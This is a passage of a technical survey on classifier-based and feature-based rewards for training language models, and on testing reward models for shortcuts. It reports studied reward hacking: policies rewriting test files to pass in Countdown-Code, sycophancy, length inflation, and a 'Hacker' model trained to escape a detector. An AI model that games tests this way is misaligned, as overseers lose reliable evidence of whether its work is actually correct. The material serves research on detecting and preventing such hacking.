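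Qwen2.5-3B, trained on GPT-5-Chat's demonstrations and judged by Qwen2.5-72B, scored 47.06 on the LMSYS prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 48.44 with GAD and 50.19 with GRGC. The judge preferred its answer to a reference answer 18.4%, 25.1% and 45.3% of the time, respectively. GRGC needed both of its changes for the full gain, since the calibration alone scored 47.52, below GAD, and the power transform alone scored 48.88. GRGC also did better when the demonstrations came from ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0.

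Tests that need no judge are more useful here, because a model can't do well on them by sounding like GPT-5-Chat. On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 46.4% before training, 39.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% after GRGC. GAD had raised the policy's judge score from 41.93 to 46.05, but its mathematics got slightly worse. Some loss is unsurprising, since only 3.4% of the training prompts involved mathematics, but the result shows that closer imitation can raise a judge's score without making the policy more capable.

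Cui and colleagues say that standard adversarial distillation suffers from strong length inflation and that GRGC avoids it. These are the average lengths in tokens on the LMSYS prompts:

| Policy | GPT-5-Chat | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 329.1 | 338.9 | 318.2 | 438.0 | 328.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 329.1 | 317.8 | 310.4 | 396.1 | 335.7 |

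The figures for the 3B policy, apart from GRGC's, are identical to those in the original GAD paper. Two independent training runs would be very unlikely to agree to a tenth of a token, especially as the GRGC experiments used one adversarial pass instead of two. So these figures probably come from the earlier measurement. The 1.5B results are new, and in them GAD's answers were 20% longer than GPT-5-Chat's.

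The two papers therefore agree on what happened, and both report 438 tokens for the same policy. Chi and colleagues called GAD stable because they compared that length with a frozen run that reached 1,300 tokens, whereas Cui and colleagues called it inflated compared with GPT-5-Chat's 329. Refitting prevented runaway growth in length but left the outputs moderately longer than GPT-5-Chat's.

It is less clear why GRGC would remove that excess. Its two changes spread the scores out without altering which features the classifier rewards, so a classifier that scored long answers higher would still rank them first. Part of GAD's padding may come from noise in groups with nearly equal scores, where a slight bias towards length can determine the whole update. Cui and colleagues did not test this, and they reported lengths for only two small policies on one test set.

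### Distillation on teacher probabilities

When the demonstrator is an open model, a developer can do without a classifier. The policy writes an answer, and the stronger model computes how probable it finds each token. The reward for a token is

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

with p now the stronger model's probability. This is the density ratio a source classifier tries to estimate, one token at a time, and it is always up to date because q is the current policy.

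On-policy distillation can still reward bad text. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Cui, Yan and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with the stronger Qwen3-4B as the teacher. After training, 99.4% of the small model's responses ran into the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Qwen3-4B hit the limit in 2.1% of its own responses, and none were severely repetitive. The small model's accuracy still rose, from 0.2% to 5.4%.

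The fault existed before training began, when Qwen3-4B gave the highest rewards to the untrained policy's long and repetitive responses, although Qwen3-4B seldom writes that way itself. This is probably because once a text has started repeating, the next repetition is easy to predict, so each token gets a high probability. The update scores each token given the text before it and does not penalise the policy for having started the loop.

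Two simple measures helped. Excluding from training the responses that hit the limit raised average accuracy over four competition sets from 10.16% to 13.24%. Starting from a fine-tuned policy, which rarely produced such text, gave 16.38% and avoided the collapse. With another pair of models, the same kind of training worked well from the start and raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%.

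## Restricting what the reward model can see

Refitting weakens a shortcut only after the policy has begun to exploit it. Another remedy is to remove irrelevant features before the response reaches the classifier. A feature map f reduces each response y to a description z = f(y), which might be a few numbers, an extracted piece of code or a short summary. The classifier then has to distinguish demonstrations from policy outputs using z alone.

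### What a feature map changes

Many different responses can have the same z. Adding up their probabilities gives p_f(z) for the demonstrations and q_f(z) for the policy, and the optimal logit becomes

$$\log\frac{p_f(z)}{q_f(z)}$$

Two responses with the same z get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. In the quotation-mark example, if the map keeps only whether the answer is right, the reward is 0.98 for correcting a wrong answer and zero for using curly marks.

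The policy then matches the demonstrations only in z. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to q(y) exp(r(f(y))/β), and the exponential is the same for all responses that share a z. Training therefore changes how often each z occurs but keeps the policy's original mix of responses within it. In the example, curly marks would stay at 5%. But if the policy's right answers already used curly marks more often than its wrong ones, making right answers more common would also make the marks more common, even though the feature map removes any direct reward for them.

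PARED's eight named features are a map of this kind, and leaving length out of them removed most of the damage caused by a frozen reward. Wiliński and colleagues note that the map sets the scope of the reward.

### Combining the classifier with a correctness check

Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as tests that a program must pass. Training on the result of the check alone, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), ignores everything the check does not measure. VARL, a method from July 2026, multiplies the check by D, the output of a source classifier:

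$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}] \cdot D(f(y), x)$$

A response that fails the check gets zero, however human it looks.

VARL's developers considered several forms of the classifier's reward. The logit can be negative, so a correct answer in an unusual style could earn less than the zero given to a wrong answer. The probability D is always positive, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. D also never exceeds 1, which makes the updates less noisy.

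The classifier trains only on policy outputs that pass the check. Failed outputs get no reward anyway, and including them would let the classifier do well by spotting obvious errors. In the table's quotation-mark example, D is the reward, and the combined method's classifier trains only on right answers.

| Answer | Classifier alone, at the start | Check times classifier, at the start | Check times classifier, once quotation marks match |
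|---|---|---|---|
| right, curly | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| wrong, curly | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| right, straight | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| wrong, straight | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The check stops wrong answers with curly marks from scoring well, but right answers with curly marks still score higher than right answers with straight marks. At the start, a right answer with straight marks earns only 0.05 more than a wrong one. Once refitting has removed the reward for curly marks, every right answer earns 0.50. That reward remains when the policy becomes as accurate as the demonstrator, so the policy can become more accurate than the demonstrator.

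The developers also took several measures to keep training stable. The classifier trains alone for the first 20 steps, and after that it updates only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%. Half of its negative examples come from recent passing outputs, and the other half come from a reservoir, an approximately uniform sample of all passing outputs since training began. The reservoir goes back much further than the pool of about 16 steps that Ma and colleagues used, so it could also make an outdated shortcut last longer.

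### Why not use the raw text?

VARL's developers tested raw text as the classifier's input in a story-writing task. The classifier relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated widely during training. Training was also less stable, and the policy earned a lower reward from the check. Refitting alone had therefore not been enough.

*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a related failure in training a chatbot to sound human. A model judged whether each sentence came from a person or a machine, and using its verdict as the chatbot's reward led to severe reward hacking.

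For stories, VARL's feature map replaces each story with a description written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the classifier reads instead. The description covers plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality, with at most three sentences on each. In a coding puzzle described below, the map keeps the finished program files and discards the reasoning that came before them.

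The story description still covers some surface features. Its instructions require it to describe the tone and whether the writing is concise or repetitive, so it can still reveal some information about length. This seems to have done much less harm than giving the classifier the full text.

### Bug fixing with and without the check

The bug-fixing task used faulty Python programs from programming competitions, 22,000 for training and 500 for testing. The demonstrations were fixes written by people. Policies trained with RLVR became accurate but tended to rewrite whole programs. Supervised fine-tuning gave small edits but low accuracy. VARL matched RLVR's accuracy with much smaller edits, which are usually easier for a programmer to review.

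The most informative run used the classifier's reward without the check. The policy learned to make small, human-like edits, but its accuracy did not improve. This classifier trained on all the policy's outputs, including fixes that did not work, so correctness helped separate the sources, and an ideal classifier would have rewarded working fixes. The policy could learn to produce them, as it did when the reward included the check. The run seems to have lacked a usable reward for correctness.

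Simplicity bias is a plausible explanation, because the size of an edit is visible in the text, while judging whether a fix works requires following the program's logic. The experiment does not show which features the classifier used, but human demonstrations of correct work did not produce a reward that taught correctness.

An example from the paper's appendix shows the difference between the methods. A program used the wrong operator for powers and also saved the output of Python's `sort()` method, which returns nothing. The fine-tuned policy corrected the operator but missed the second error. The RLVR policy rewrote the program, but the new version was still incorrect. VARL fixed both errors and left the rest almost unchanged.

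### Stories by people and by policies

The story demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated human responses to writing prompts on Reddit. No program can check whether a story is good, so a Gemini judge that compared two stories replaced the correctness check. GPT-5.5 judged the final policies on 200 new prompts.

RLVR had the highest win rate, slightly above VARL's, but its stories became much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL improved the win rate while keeping its stories varied and closer to the human ones. A stronger KL penalty made RLVR's stories somewhat more human-like but lowered its win rate, and they never came as close to the human stories as VARL's did.

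The classifier's reward alone kept the policy close to the human stories but raised the win rate only marginally. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate. In one story in the appendix from the fine-tuned model, the hero takes a deep breath five times and his heart swells with joy three times. VARL's story for the same prompt is less repetitive but has a plot hole. It raises the question of where a missing brother's pack and bow are, then has the hero repairing them without having found them.

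The measure of closeness somewhat favours VARL because it sorts stories by properties such as tone, plot structure, originality and descriptiveness, which overlap with the headings in the classifier's description. The win rates are more independent because the final judge was made by a different company than the training judge and the model that wrote the descriptions.

### A flawed correctness check

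The third task, Countdown-Code, deliberately lets the policy cheat. The policy has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the test file, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The training reward uses the returned test file, while a separate gold reward uses the original. The hacking rate is the average difference between the two rewards.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this kind of cheating. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B after supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations. RLVR produced hacking rates above 96% at all three KL weights tested (0, 0.001 and 0.01). VARL's hacking rate was 1%, and its accuracy nearly matched that of a policy trained directly on the gold reward. The KL penalty didn't prevent hacking, probably because a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one.

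Early in VARL's training, around step 30, the policy briefly cheated more often. The developers suggest that cheating then became a sign that an answer came from the policy, so the classifier gave cheating answers a lower reward. Multiplying the classifier's reward by the test reward mattered because, when the developers added the two instead, a cheating answer could still earn points for passing the altered test.

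The final cheating rate of 1% is lower than the theory predicts. Suppose that cheating is the only difference the classifier can detect. If 10% of the demonstrations cheat but only 1% of the policy's passing answers do, the optimal classifier gives cheating a D of 0.91 and honest answers 0.48. It would encourage cheating until the policy cheated as often as the demonstrations do. The policy may have cheated too rarely by then for this reward to affect its training, or the classifier may not have learned to detect cheating. The low rate does not guarantee that VARL would not reinforce bad behaviour found in its demonstrations.

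The classifier alone also produced little cheating and no meaningful improvement in accuracy. With the check, the policy learned to try many combinations before answering. The feature map helped by hiding the reasoning from the classifier, so the policy did not have to reason in the demonstrator's style.

### Can a feature map still reveal the source?

Removing the obvious marks of a source often leaves others. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* trained classifiers to tell which of four small open models wrote an answer. The classifiers were right 96.3% of the time on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the models had to write one short paragraph, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model paraphrased or translated the text, and well above chance after summarising, so even a summary like VARL's can carry traces of the source.

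*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) found that rewriting hid the source more effectively than in the first study. Before rewriting, a classifier based on word frequencies was 98.7% accurate at identifying which of seven models had written a passage. Its accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style, compared with about 14% for guessing. The classifiers may explain part of the difference, since the first study fine-tuned a language model to recognise the sources.

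Rewriting left differences that still distinguished the models' texts from the human passages used for comparison. Rewriting may therefore work better when the demonstrations come from another model than when people wrote them, but one collection of human passages is not enough to establish this.

Some of the remaining differences may be ones the developer wants the classifier to use. *StoryScope* (2026) ignored style and described stories by narrative choices, such as the order of events and how much control characters have over them. These features alone separated human from AI stories with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 93.2%. AI stories tended to explain their themes too much and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. Rewarding these differences may improve the policy's writing, but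 flashbacks alone don't make a story better, and the policy could insert ones that add nothing.

### Matching averages without a classifier

A developer can also compare features directly. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduced energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which uses a frozen copy of the initial policy to turn each text into a long list of numbers, φ. Training tries to bring the policy's average φ for each prompt close to that of the demonstrations. The reward for a policy sample ŷ is

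$$r(\hat y) = 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\phi(y) \;-\; 2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tilde y)]$$

where y is the demonstration and ỹ another sample from the current policy for the same prompt. The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration. The second penalises similarity to what the policy usually writes, which keeps its samples varied.

Averaged over demonstrations, this gives each feature a weight equal to twice the difference between its average in the demonstrations and its average in the policy's outputs. If φ in the quotation-mark example records only whether an answer is correct and whether it uses curly marks, each as 0 or 1, correcting an answer earns 0.4 and switching to curly marks earns 1.8. The shortcut still dominates, though slightly less than under the logit. The reward for curly marks falls to zero, without refitting a classifier, once the policy uses them as often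 as the demonstrations do, and it turns negative if the policy uses them more often.

EBFT takes φ from three layers of the frozen network and rescales it so that a few strong directions do not dominate. The policy generates only eight tokens at a time, starting from many points in the training text. Each sample is as long as the piece of demonstration it is compared with, so the policy can gain little by padding.

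Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on human-curated sentence pairs for translation. The coding scores below are the share of problems solved. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Training data | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions with solutions | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
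| Code without questions | 47.3% | 50.4% | not applicable | 54.8% |
| Translation (COMET) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |

These are the best results for each method across several settings. RLVR's translation score rose to 0.724 when it started from a fine-tuned policy, and EBFT's rose to 0.734. The coding results are good evidence of better content because programs checked the answers. EBFT also gave held-out solutions a higher probability than supervised fine-tuning did, whereas RLVR made them less probable than they were before training.

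It is less clear that the features help by capturing meaning. Replacing the trained feature network with one that had random weights hurt performance only modestly, and a larger trained network did not help further. Jelassi and colleagues want φ to be rich enough that matching its averages means matching the whole distribution. If they succeed, the policy will also copy the demonstrator's irrelevant habits. EBFT is therefore better at keeping the policy from exaggerating a habit than at keeping it from learning one.

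### Limiting the amount of information

An older approach lets the classifier choose its own features but limits how much it can learn about each input. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, added an encoder that turns the input x into a noisy code z, which is all the classifier sees. Training minimises the usual classification loss subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(E(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big] \le I_c$$

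E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for one input, and r(z) is a fixed normal distribution that does not depend on the input. The closer the two are, the less the code reveals about the input. The left-hand side is an upper limit on the information that z carries about x. With equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, perfect classification needs one bit, so a limit below one bit guarantees that their codes overlap to some extent. The program adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to stay near the limit.

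The researchers tested the method on a simulated humanoid that had to copy human motion-capture recordings, one per skill. The table gives the average joint rotation error in radians. The third column shows results with an added penalty on steep changes in the classifier's output, and the last shows results for policies trained on a hand-designed reward.

| Skill | GAIL | With bottleneck | With bottleneck and gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
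|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spinkick | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck also let the humanoid learn to run from a video of a simulated runner, which GAIL failed to do. With the bottleneck, the classifier's score depended more on coherent areas around the runner.

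Limiting the information the classifier receives helps when it would otherwise be too accurate to give the policy a useful reward, but the limit does not select for relevant information. Peng and colleagues describe the code as keeping the "most discerning differences" between the sources, and a shortcut may be the most discerning difference. In the quotation-mark example, the type of mark provides 0.71 bits of information about the source, while correctness provides only 0.03. A classifier limited to half a bit would use that capacity to encode the type of mark. A tight limit could even make the problem worse by removing the weaker evidence about correctness.

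### Choosing the features

A hand-chosen map avoids that problem only if the developer knows which differences matter. The VARL paper describes choosing the map as a way to add knowledge of the task, and notes that with language models this may mean writing a prompt that asks for the right properties rather than programming a measurement for each one. Writing a prompt is easier, but the choice of map still strongly affects what the policy learns, and a developer can choose badly, as PARED's length feature showed.

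Features produced by another model reflect that model's judgement. Gemini's story descriptions include opinions on originality and emotional impact, and PARED relies on another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. If the describing model mislabels ornate prose as original, that error becomes part of the classifier's input. A policy could also learn to write stories that get misleading descriptions. Because the describing model stays fixed, refitting the classifier would help only if those descriptions differed from the ones given to human stories.

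Leaving a feature out has the opposite risk. If a map for medical answers records tone and organisation but not the recommended dose, the reward model cannot penalise a wrong dose. A separate check could catch the error, but VARL needs such a check in addition to demonstrations, and many tasks do not have one. The classifier's AUC would not reveal the omission, because it can fall to 0.5 when the policy matches the demonstrations in every listed feature, even if its doses are still wrong.

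## Testing and correcting shortcuts with altered responses

A developer who doubts that a feature map removed every shortcut, or who never used one, can test the finished reward model for shortcuts. Most research on such tests, and on corrections based on them, concerns reward models trained on preference labels. The tests only need a model that gives scores, so with small changes they also work on models trained on source labels. The corrections transfer less well because most of them rely on examples that go against the shortcut, such as pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one, and source-labelled data may contain none.

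### Predicting the label from one feature

The simplest test, which does not involve the reward model, is to measure a suspect feature in every demonstration and policy output, fit a classifier to that feature alone, and compute the classifier's AUC on held-out prompts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) suggests several features that a short program can compute, including the numbers of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

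A high AUC shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the reward model uses it. A low AUC does not rule out a problem either, as *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found for length. They trained reward models on three preference datasets, then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against those reward models. The datasets were WebGPT, where people labelled the answers; Stack, where upvotes ranked them; and RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers, one under a prompt designed to make it worse.

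| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after policy training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

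Length predicted the WebGPT labels only slightly better than chance, yet the reward model trained on them followed length more closely than the other reward models did. It had learned little from most of the pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into 20-token length ranges and measuring how much the reward rose within each range.

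They also trained policies on a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred these policies to the fine-tuned starting point 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, about as often as they preferred policies trained on the learned reward (58% and 63%). The judges may themselves be biased toward long answers, and all the models are now old.

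Balancing the data by length did not work reliably. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, by similar amounts. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers that the judges preferred. On WebGPT, however, the resulting reward model was only 52.6% accurate, and on RLCD the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. RLCD's labels are the most similar of the three to source labels, because they record how a program produced each answer rather than a comparison of the two. The RLCD result is limited evidence because it comes from one dataset, but it is a reason not to rely on balancing alone.

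### Editing one feature at a time

A more direct test changes the answers and watches the score:

1. Take answers from both sources.
2. Change one feature, for instance by removing the bold type, and leave the rest alone.
3. Score both versions and average the difference.
4. Compare that difference with the effect of a real improvement, such as correcting a wrong final answer.

The last step provides a scale for judging the size of the effect. In the quotation-mark example, the test would measure an effect of 5.89 for the marks and 0.98 for correctness. A large effect shows that the model responds to the feature or to something else that the edit changed. A small effect is evidence only about answers like the ones tested. Even a small weight can cause harm once a policy makes the feature extreme enough, as happened with joint speed in Tien and colleagues' robot arm.

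*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measures length bias in five preference-trained reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Llama-3.1-8B answered school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words) for each problem. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the original or the longer version of the correct answer.

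All five models failed the test. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer had its normal length, but chose it at a high rate when it was lengthened. Several newer models did the opposite and were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A test only for a preference for longer answers would miss this fault.

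The researchers also used the edited answers to correct for length bias. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over the long answers and over the short ones, then removed the direction between the two averages before computing the score. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

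Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor particular language models' writing. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than it typically was under the others, and correlated this with the reward. Over 4,800 answers, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but every reward model reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Training on preference labels therefore doesn't keep authorship from influencing the reward. They class this as a bias that removing a single direction does not fix.

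The same measurement would be hard to interpret for a source-trained reward. Its optimal score is log(p/q), so it should rise as an answer becomes more probable under the demonstrator relative to the model. The correlation would be evidence of a shortcut only if the answers being compared were equal in quality.

### Does an edit leave quality alone?

Swapping quotation marks doesn't affect a response's quality, but other edits can. A 477-word solution to a school problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one, so a reward model that scores it slightly lower isn't clearly wrong. Fein's team partly avoid this difficulty by checking whether the long correct answer still scores higher than an incorrect one, as it should on almost any view of quality.

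When a language model rewrites a response to change its length, it can also change the wording, tone and layout. *BiasReducer* (2026) corrects for this when testing verbosity, emoji and exclamation marks by subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite. Suppose an answer scores 1.0, a longer rewrite scores 2.6, and a rewrite by the same model at the original length scores 2.1. Length then accounts for 0.5 of the increase and rewriting for 1.1. *RATE* (2024), which estimates the effect of an attribute on reward from imperfect rewrites, describes another check, which is to rewrite the response again to reverse the edit. If this does not restore the original score, the rewriting has changed more than the attribute.

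Controls matter more when the reward model is trained on labels that mark each response as a demonstration or a model output. If GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and also rewrites the policy's answers for the test, the rewrites may score higher because they resemble the demonstrations, regardless of how their length changes. Using a simple program is safer when it can make the same edit.

Adding the demonstrator's habits to policy outputs is probably more reliable than removing them from demonstrations. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two judge models rated edits from 1 to 10. Direct rewrites that added an attribute averaged about 9.4, while those that removed one averaged 8.0 and 8.4. Guiding the rewrite with evidence about the attribute raised the ratings for removals above 9. However, a good rating from a judge does not prove that an edit left quality unchanged.

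### Ranking answers from one source

The third test checks whether the reward model can rank the policy's own answers by quality, as it will need to in training. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer gets quality labels from a program, from people, or from a judge unrelated to the demonstrator. The developer then measures the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Recognising the demonstrator doesn't help here, because the policy writes all the answers. PARED's best-of-16 experiment was a test of this kind.

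A poor result shows the reward is unsuitable for selection or training, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. A good result applies only to the answers the policy writes now, so the test needs repeating as the policy changes. An AUC below 0.5, as in PARED's frozen run, suggests the test is overdue.

Correlations between reward and length also need to be measured among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers that best-of-N and GRPO compare. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examined a correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, it became stronger on three of the four reward models, with shorter answers now tending to score higher. On mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlation became stronger on all four models,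 with longer answers tending to score higher.

### PRISM

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat a shortcut as a transformation, such as lengthening an answer or making it more flattering, that should leave the reward unchanged. Their method, PRISM, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \text{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

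Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and Φⱼ a measurement of shortcut j. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar measurements and close to 0 when they differ, so the model has to separate similar-looking answers by a wider margin. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a shortcut within a training batch.

Although its theory is based on transformations, PRISM does not alter any answers. It measures length and vocabulary with a program and has GPT-4o rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The developer must therefore name the shortcuts in advance, and can easily name the wrong ones. PRISM's list includes helpfulness, which a reward model should usually reward, and penalizing its correlation with the reward would discourage the model from doing so.

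The theory also matches the implementation only loosely. Ye's team prove their results for a K that doesn't change when either answer is transformed, but a K based on the difference in length changes when one answer gets longer. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, the margin term can raise a pair's influence on training by at most about 11%, so the correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect.

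Ye and colleagues used PRISM to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a combination of eight open preference datasets. On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 83.6 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a model of the same size and 87.0 for the best rival method. On RM-Bench, which tests whether subtle changes in content and style mislead a reward model, PRISM averaged 71.0, and the best of the other models listed averaged 70.1. Those models had different training data, and Ye and colleagues give no error bars.

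On RM-Bench's Hard level, surface cues are a poor guide to the better answer. PRISM got 46.9% of those pairs right, compared with 90.6% on the Easy level. Its Hard score is worse than guessing and lower than those of several other models, one of which reached 53.0%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that PRISM's rewards have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Part of the explanation may be that PRISM penalizes correlation across batches of different prompts, which can leave a correlation among responses to the same prompt.

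On AlpacaEval 2, policies chosen or trained with PRISM did better than those from three other reward models, with and without an adjustment for length. This result is more informative than benchmark accuracy, but the tests used best-of-8 and DPO, which both put less pressure on the reward than a long reinforcement learning run.

### DynaCF

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a program to make several altered versions of each preferred answer before training. The program removes headings and bullets, shortens the answer if it is much longer than the rejected one, neutralises confident or flattering phrases, or deletes repetition. It follows separate, gentler rules for mathematics and code.

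During training, the current reward model scores the altered versions. Let m be the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and m′ the margin after an edit. The pair's sensitivity s and its weight w in the Bradley–Terry loss are

$$s=\text{average of }|m-m'|+\mu\cdot(\text{share of edits with }m'<0),\qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

If the margin is 2.0 and two edits change it to 1.6 and 1.2, s is 0.6 and the pair keeps 40% of its weight. An edit that makes the rejected answer win adds a penalty, set by μ. The aim is for the model to learn mainly from pairs whose outcome doesn't depend on presentation.

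The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and compared DynaCF with ordinary training on the same data.

| Accuracy (%) | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
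| RewardBench 2, overall | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The gain on the Hard level is large, with almost no loss on the Easy level. Some of the gain may come from length alone, since *Patterning in Practice* (2026) found that reweighting preference pairs by length was enough to raise accuracy on the same Hard level. The larger model barely improved on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against either reward, so nobody knows whether the improved model is harder to exploit.

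Recomputing the sensitivities throughout training gave the best result and added about 12% overhead. When the team computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Sensitivities computed before the model has learned any shortcuts cannot identify which pairs will teach them.

DynaCF needs a list of surface features, rules for changing them, and a way to reject bad edits. An altered answer must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, and code and mathematics answers must also keep every number. An edit that deleted the word "not" would pass this check. Liu's team accept that some edits may remove useful information or leave the shortcut in place, in which case the method will reduce the weight of good training pairs.

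### Adversarial Reward Auditing

PRISM and DynaCF only address features that someone has listed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train one language model, the Hacker, to find answers that exploit a frozen reward model. A small network, the Auditor, learns to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activations. With A for the Auditor's estimate that an answer is genuine, the Hacker maximises

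$$r(x,y)+0.5\log A-0.1\,\mathrm{KL}$$

so it looks for answers that score well and escape detection.

Some high-scoring Hacker answers may simply be good, so the method compares each one with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt before choosing negative examples for the Auditor. It selects those that score above the preferred answer and whose activations in the reward model differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The positive examples are preferred answers that also pass a task-specific check.

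In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and a new policy trains on

$$r(x,y)\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula requires positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

The team tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The fourth column gives the results when the reward model is retrained on the Hacker's answers without an Auditor.

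| | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Summary overlap with reference (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

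The Auditor also did better than a KL penalty, an ensemble of reward models and three published corrections, and results were similar with two other policy models. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut response length from 347 to 178 tokens, which suggests it can catch some exploits it wasn't trained on. Transfer to and from code cheating was weaker.

The detection scores are weaker evidence that the method works than the policy results, because the measurements of sycophancy, length and code cheating don't depend on the Auditor. The Auditor's positives come from an existing dataset and its negatives come from the Hacker, so it is itself a source classifier and could partly be learning to recognise the Hacker's writing. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both sets from the same distribution and ruled out one shortcut, in which the Auditor relies only on the direction used to select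 its negatives, but the two sets still differ in authorship.

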